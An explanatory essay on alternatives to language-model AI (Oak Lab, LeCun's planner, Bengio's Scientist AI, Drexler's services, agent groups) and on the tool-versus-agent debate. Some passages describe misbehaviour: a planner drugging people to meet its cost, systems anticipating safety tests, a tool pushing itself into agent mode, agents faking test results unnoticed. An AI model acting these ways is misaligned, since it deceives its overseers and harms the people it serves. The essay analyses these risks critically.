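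The company's ideas go back to Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton looked at decades of work on chess, Go, speech and vision, and found that in each field researchers built their own knowledge into programs, which helped for a while. Then a more general method that could use more computing power, through search or learning, overtook them.

Enthusiasts for language models often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* as support. Sutton partly agrees with them. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls language models a positive example because they made good use of computation, and a negative one because they depend on a finite supply of human text. *From AGI to ASI*, the 2026 Google DeepMind report, adds that more computing power for brute-force search achieves little in almost any real problem, including chess,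 and that the big gains came from searching more efficiently. The Bitter Lesson is a good reason to prefer methods that scale, but not a way to predict which of two scalable methods will win.

Sutton and Javed add the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complicated than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. On this view, no agent can learn everything in advance, so it has to keep learning about whatever part of the world it is in. Sutton considers synthetic training data "a big mistake" for the same reason. Javed asks who would produce it without the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

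Their technical plan starts with two changes to how networks learn. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, Sutton wants the network to learn a separate step size αᵢ for each weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the direction and size of the weight change computed from the new example, before it is multiplied by the step size. Suppose a weight that matters for French grammar has a step size of 0.0001 and a little-used weight has one of 0.1. If both have the same gᵢ, the little-used weight changes 1,000 times as much, and the model retains its French grammar.

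The other change is continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps replacing a few little-used units with new ones that have random weights. Sutton's group published it in *Nature* in 2024. In one test, they gave an ordinary network a long series of image-recognition tasks, and its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. With continual backprop, the network kept learning well. This is a solid result about learning new things, but it doesn't address the separate problem of forgetting old ones, which Sutton calls "totally curable".

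Oak Lab also wants to build a planner. 钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, explains that the design's name, OaK, stands for Options and Knowledge. An option is a course of action that lasts for some time, such as flying to another city. The agent would discover its own options, learn a model of where each one leads, and use the model to plan far ahead. In the interview, Sutton says that no system in the field has learned a model and then planned with it. MuZero did this, but Javed narrows Sutton's claim to models whose abstractions the system discovered for itself.

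The long-term target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware. Sutton estimates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a version that needs 2,000 watts today would need about 20 by then. The same rate gives only a tenfold improvement in five years.

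Oak Lab's founders are less opposed to language models than headlines suggest. Javed says companies can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. Javed also expects the new algorithms to work on a language model trained with them from scratch. If they do, OpenAI or Google could adopt them, and Oak Lab's success would make language models more like RL agents rather than replace them.

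### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun set out his design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its most important parts are:

- **A predictor**, which takes a summary of the current situation and a possible action, and predicts a summary of what comes next.
- **A cost module**, which gives each situation a number that is higher the worse it is. Engineers fix part of it permanently. A trainable critic estimates the costs that will arrive later.
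- **A planner**, which searches for actions whose predicted results have the lowest total cost.

In symbols, the planner chooses actions a₁ to a_T to minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ = Predict(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The predictor learns mainly by watching video. It learns to predict an abstract summary instead of every pixel. LeCun prefers this because a summary can leave out details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

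Meta tested part of this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. It trained the network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot video. The network could then plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and moved them elsewhere in 65–80% of trials. The system used no reward. But the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so the robot didn't work out the task itself, and moving objects is much simpler than running a company.

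LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

Byrnes argued in 2023 that the design has the same flaw as other RL agents. A cost is a negative reward and the critic is a value function, so the system closely resembles brain-like AGI, despite LeCun's low opinion of RL. Programmers fix in advance the cost it plans to minimise, and choosing that cost is the same unsolved problem as choosing a reward function for brain-like AGI. LeCun suggests, for example, a drive to perceive joy in nearby humans, which a good enough planner might satisfy by drugging them.

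LeCun usually replies that engineers will add guardrails, which are further cost functions that the system can't change, and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks a machine won't want to dominate anyone unless people build in that desire.

Guardrails can stop an agent from choosing dangerous plans, but they can fail when the agent misjudges the danger. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a crowded square in 2 minutes or go around it in 5. Crossing carries a 1% chance of hitting someone, and the robot is designed to treat a collision as equivalent to 100 minutes of delay. Crossing then counts as 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3 minutes, which is less than 5, so the robot crosses. With a penalty above 300 minutes, it would go around. Engineers could instead forbid any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of a collision, but the robot would still rely on its own prediction of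 that chance. If it compares thousands of plans, it will tend to pick ones whose risk it has underestimated.

LeCun's comparison with jet engines is reasonable for a delivery robot, because engineers can find such errors by testing. The comparison is much weaker for a system that plans years ahead and can anticipate the tests. Omohundro's argument also doesn't assume that the system wants to dominate, because resources help with almost any goal.

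### Designs meant not to be agents

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would explain the world without trying to change it. Bengio and colleagues described it in a February 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part proposes theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions. It weighs each theory by how probable the data make it:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

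The sum runs over all the theories. The training is a form of prediction, but whereas a language model learns what people write, Scientist AI should treat "someone wrote that this drug is safe" as a fact to explain, and the writer's honesty as only one possible explanation.

One proposed use is to check the actions of ordinary agents. For example, an agent might be about to run a command that has a 0.1% chance of causing harm according to a theory with a 90% probability, and a 20% chance according to a rival theory with a 10% probability. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a check with a 5% limit would allow the command. A more cautious check uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible, and would block it.

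Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. It started with about $30 million in donations and more than a dozen researchers. The case for the design is still mostly theoretical. No computer can weigh every theory about the real world, so a neural network has to approximate that calculation, and its errors could be worst in unfamiliar situations, where people would most need the check.

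Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would most probably raise profits, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that the methods used to build safe designs would usually let other people build misaligned agents too. Bengio's design could therefore make a company's own AI safer without preventing anyone else from building a less safe one.

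Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes an alternative with no central system, called "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems do particular tasks with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge, a second check the design and a third estimate the cost. Together the services are general because some of them develop new ones whenever people need them. Drexler thought such services would also automate AI research, without anyone having to build a single self-improving agent.

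Drexler doesn't claim that agents will be absent or harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which Drexler says of worries about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". The main doubt about the services model is who would coordinate the services. Launching a product might take 50 services and a manager who keeps track of the company's goals over several months. Once the services are cheap, the manager is the expensive part, and customers will want to automate the manager's job too.

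### Groups of agents and DeepMind's other routes

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which can happen at the same time: more scale, new paradigms, groups of agents, and AI that speeds up AI research. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the median human at most cognitive tasks. Its definition of superintelligence is stricter than usual, requiring a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

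The case for scale rests on three trends whose effects multiply. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of each unit of computing. Together, these trends increase effective computing power roughly tenfold per year. Even if spending stopped growing, the report estimates that the cost of a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

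The report says there is "relatively broad consensus" that today's approach won't reach AGI without additions, such as working memory and continual learning. It classes these additions as developments of that approach. Its examples of a paradigm change include pretraining by RL, which Ineffable plans to do, and explicit world models, which LeCun and Sutton want. It describes such changes as nearly impossible to forecast.

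On the third route, many AGI-level agents would work together as companies do, possibly without anyone designing the whole. They could coordinate in ways people can't. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so a large firm might not need layers of managers. The report borrows the philosophical idea of a group agent, an organisation whose goals differ from those of its members. A market of Drexler's bounded services might therefore behave like an agent even if none of the services did.

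The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that more agents will help this much. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that they mainly add speed, and that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop. He notes that OpenAI's use of AI tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He roughly estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which is a problem for the fourth route. He warns that there is little experimental data and that the figures may change.

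Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. If 1% of a project has to happen one step after another, 10,000 agents can finish it at most about 99 times faster than one agent. Separate attempts help more with hard problems. If one agent has a 0.01% chance of solving a problem, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance. But copies of one model share its blind spots, and adding more copies won't help if each has no chance of solving the problem.

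OpenAI used 10,000 agents to produce its Navier–Stokes proof. This shows that a large group can solve a very hard problem, but not how many agents the problem needed, so the proof may not be the counterexample to Naam that it appears to be. Most of OpenAI's October results came from single agents, which suggests that a better model matters more than a bigger group. *From AGI to ASI* also concedes that current groups gain mostly from working in parallel. Human organisations also gain a great deal from specialists, and groups of AIs may do so later.

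The designs differ on training, construction and behaviour as follows:

| Design | Training | Construction | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reward from its own experience, with no human data | Details not public | Discovers knowledge by acting |
| Oak Lab | Continual learning from its own experience | World model, options and planner | Pursues long-term goals |
| LeCun's design | Mostly prediction from video | Predictor, cost module and planner | Minimises a fixed cost, within guardrails |
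| Scientist AI | Prediction and explanation | Theory generator and question-answerer | Answers questions and has no goals |
| AI services | Whatever suits each task | Many separate systems | Completes bounded tasks |
| Groups of agents | Same as their members | Many models exchanging messages | May pursue goals no member has |

### Tool AI and Gwern's reply

Whether Bengio's or Drexler's approach could succeed depends partly on what customers want. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this question in 2012 when he argued that AGI would probably be a tool, like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road. In Karnofsky's terms, tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest, but a tool then explains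 the calculation, while an agent takes the action.

The distinction is less clear when the explanation itself has effects. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, from the discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, considers a system that is asked to get rid of a disease and predicts how the patient will react to its report. The most effective report could be one that drives the patient to suicide. A commenter answers that a real tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents it. This would help, but engineers would have to build in that separation. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might well recommend switching itself to agent mode, since the tool is its owner's most capable resource.

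The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern's economic argument is about speed. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, making everything else instant speeds it up by at most

1 / h

If a human check takes up half the time in automated share trading, improving the software can at most double the speed. As the AI improves, the human check accounts for more of the delay, and the incentive to remove the human grows. Eventually the human may also make the results worse. Gwern notes that in chess contests between human-computer teams, the humans contributed a lot at first but later lost games through mistakes as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

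Gwern also argues that agents will be better even at thinking. Choosing what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiment to run are all decisions, so a system that can act well can also learn well. Suppose a bug first appeared in one of 1,024 versions of a program. An engineer who chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the possibilities each time and find the bug's origin in 10 tests, while one who has to choose all the tests in advance may need 1,023. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when to refrain.

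The speed argument is convincing wherever speed matters and mistakes do little harm or can be reversed. The argument about intelligence is weaker than it seems, because choosing the next test well requires only a narrow kind of agency that ends when the engineer has found the bug. The engineer doesn't need lasting goals or any interest in the wider world to do it. A Scientist AI could suggest experiments in the same way.

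People also use "agent" to mean a program that acts without being prompted, one that acts on someone's behalf, or one that has its own goals. Customers pay for the first two kinds, but it is hard to think of a customer who wants the third.

Gwern's essay also contains a warning for Ineffable. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This fits the usual method in 2026 quite well. Developers build a model's knowledge by training it to predict, then use reward to teach it to act.

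### What companies sold and trained from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the main AI products were tools. People asked ChatGPT questions and accepted or rejected the code that GitHub Copilot suggested. But there was already demand for agents, before the models were good enough. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, hobbyists tried to make agents by running it in a loop, most famously with AutoGPT, but the results usually strayed from the task or got stuck.

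Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a web browser. By the middle of that year, both companies were selling coding agents. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. These sales support the claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that laboratories make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

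Users have also begun to let agents act with less supervision, as Gwern expected. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening, which takes less of their time and preserves some human control.

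Training has changed along with the products. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the later stages of training, which often use artificial RL tasks, have in the past year started to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use. Other companies now sell simulated environments for these tasks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a San Francisco start-up, raised the money in October to build simulated workplaces where agents can learn jobs. Javed would call this a human bottleneck, because people have to build each office. Even so, it is a cheap way to give agents work experience without letting them make mistakes in a real company.

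Gwern was right that AI would move towards agents, and Karnofsky's picture of AGI as a tool like Google Maps looks much less likely than it did in 2012. But the agents people buy also resemble Drexler's services, because they take a task from a user and stop when it is over. People also still use tools such as spreadsheets, which they generally don't want to act on their own initiative.

The market therefore rewards systems that can act competently for a long time. It doesn't directly reward ruthlessness, and a company whose agent deletes a customer's files will lose business. But customers can punish only what they notice. An agent that fakes a test result looks as good as an honest one until somebody checks, so competition could favour some bad behaviour that no buyer wants.

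### What funding can show

Large investments show that a design will get a real test. Before 2026, critics of language models could fairly complain that the alternatives had too little money or computing power. A failure by Ineffable or AMI Labs would now be some evidence against its design, although a billion dollars is still far less than the leading language-model companies spend in a year.

The investments are weak evidence of which design will work. If investors think a successful Ineffable would be worth $500 billion and give it a 1% chance of success, a $5 billion valuation makes sense, ignoring delays and later share sales. They can therefore invest even if they expect it to fail. Sequoia has backed Ineffable, Oak Lab and OpenAI, whose plans differ on whether to start from human text. Investing in all three is a sensible way to spread risk, and doesn't show which plan Sequoia expects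 to succeed.

Investors also put much of their money behind well-known researchers. Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean helped to found, raised $1.2 billion in seed funding, slightly more than Ineffable, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). LawZero, which is led by a Turing Award winner but has no product to sell, started with about a fortieth of that. Investors fund designs that could make a profit, and a cautious system that mainly stops other systems from acting is harder to sell than one that does the work itself. LawZero's smaller funding is evidence about these incentives but not about whether Scientist AI is possible.

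Announcements are even weaker evidence, because founders describe what they hope to build and investors' pages repeat it. Results would be much stronger evidence. Ineffable could show an agent that learned to prove new theorems without human examples, and Oak Lab could show a large network that kept learning from a single stream of data for months and forgot little. AMI Labs could show a robot that worked out the intermediate steps of an unfamiliar task, and LawZero could show a system whose stated probabilities of harm remained accurate when it checked agents more capable than itself.
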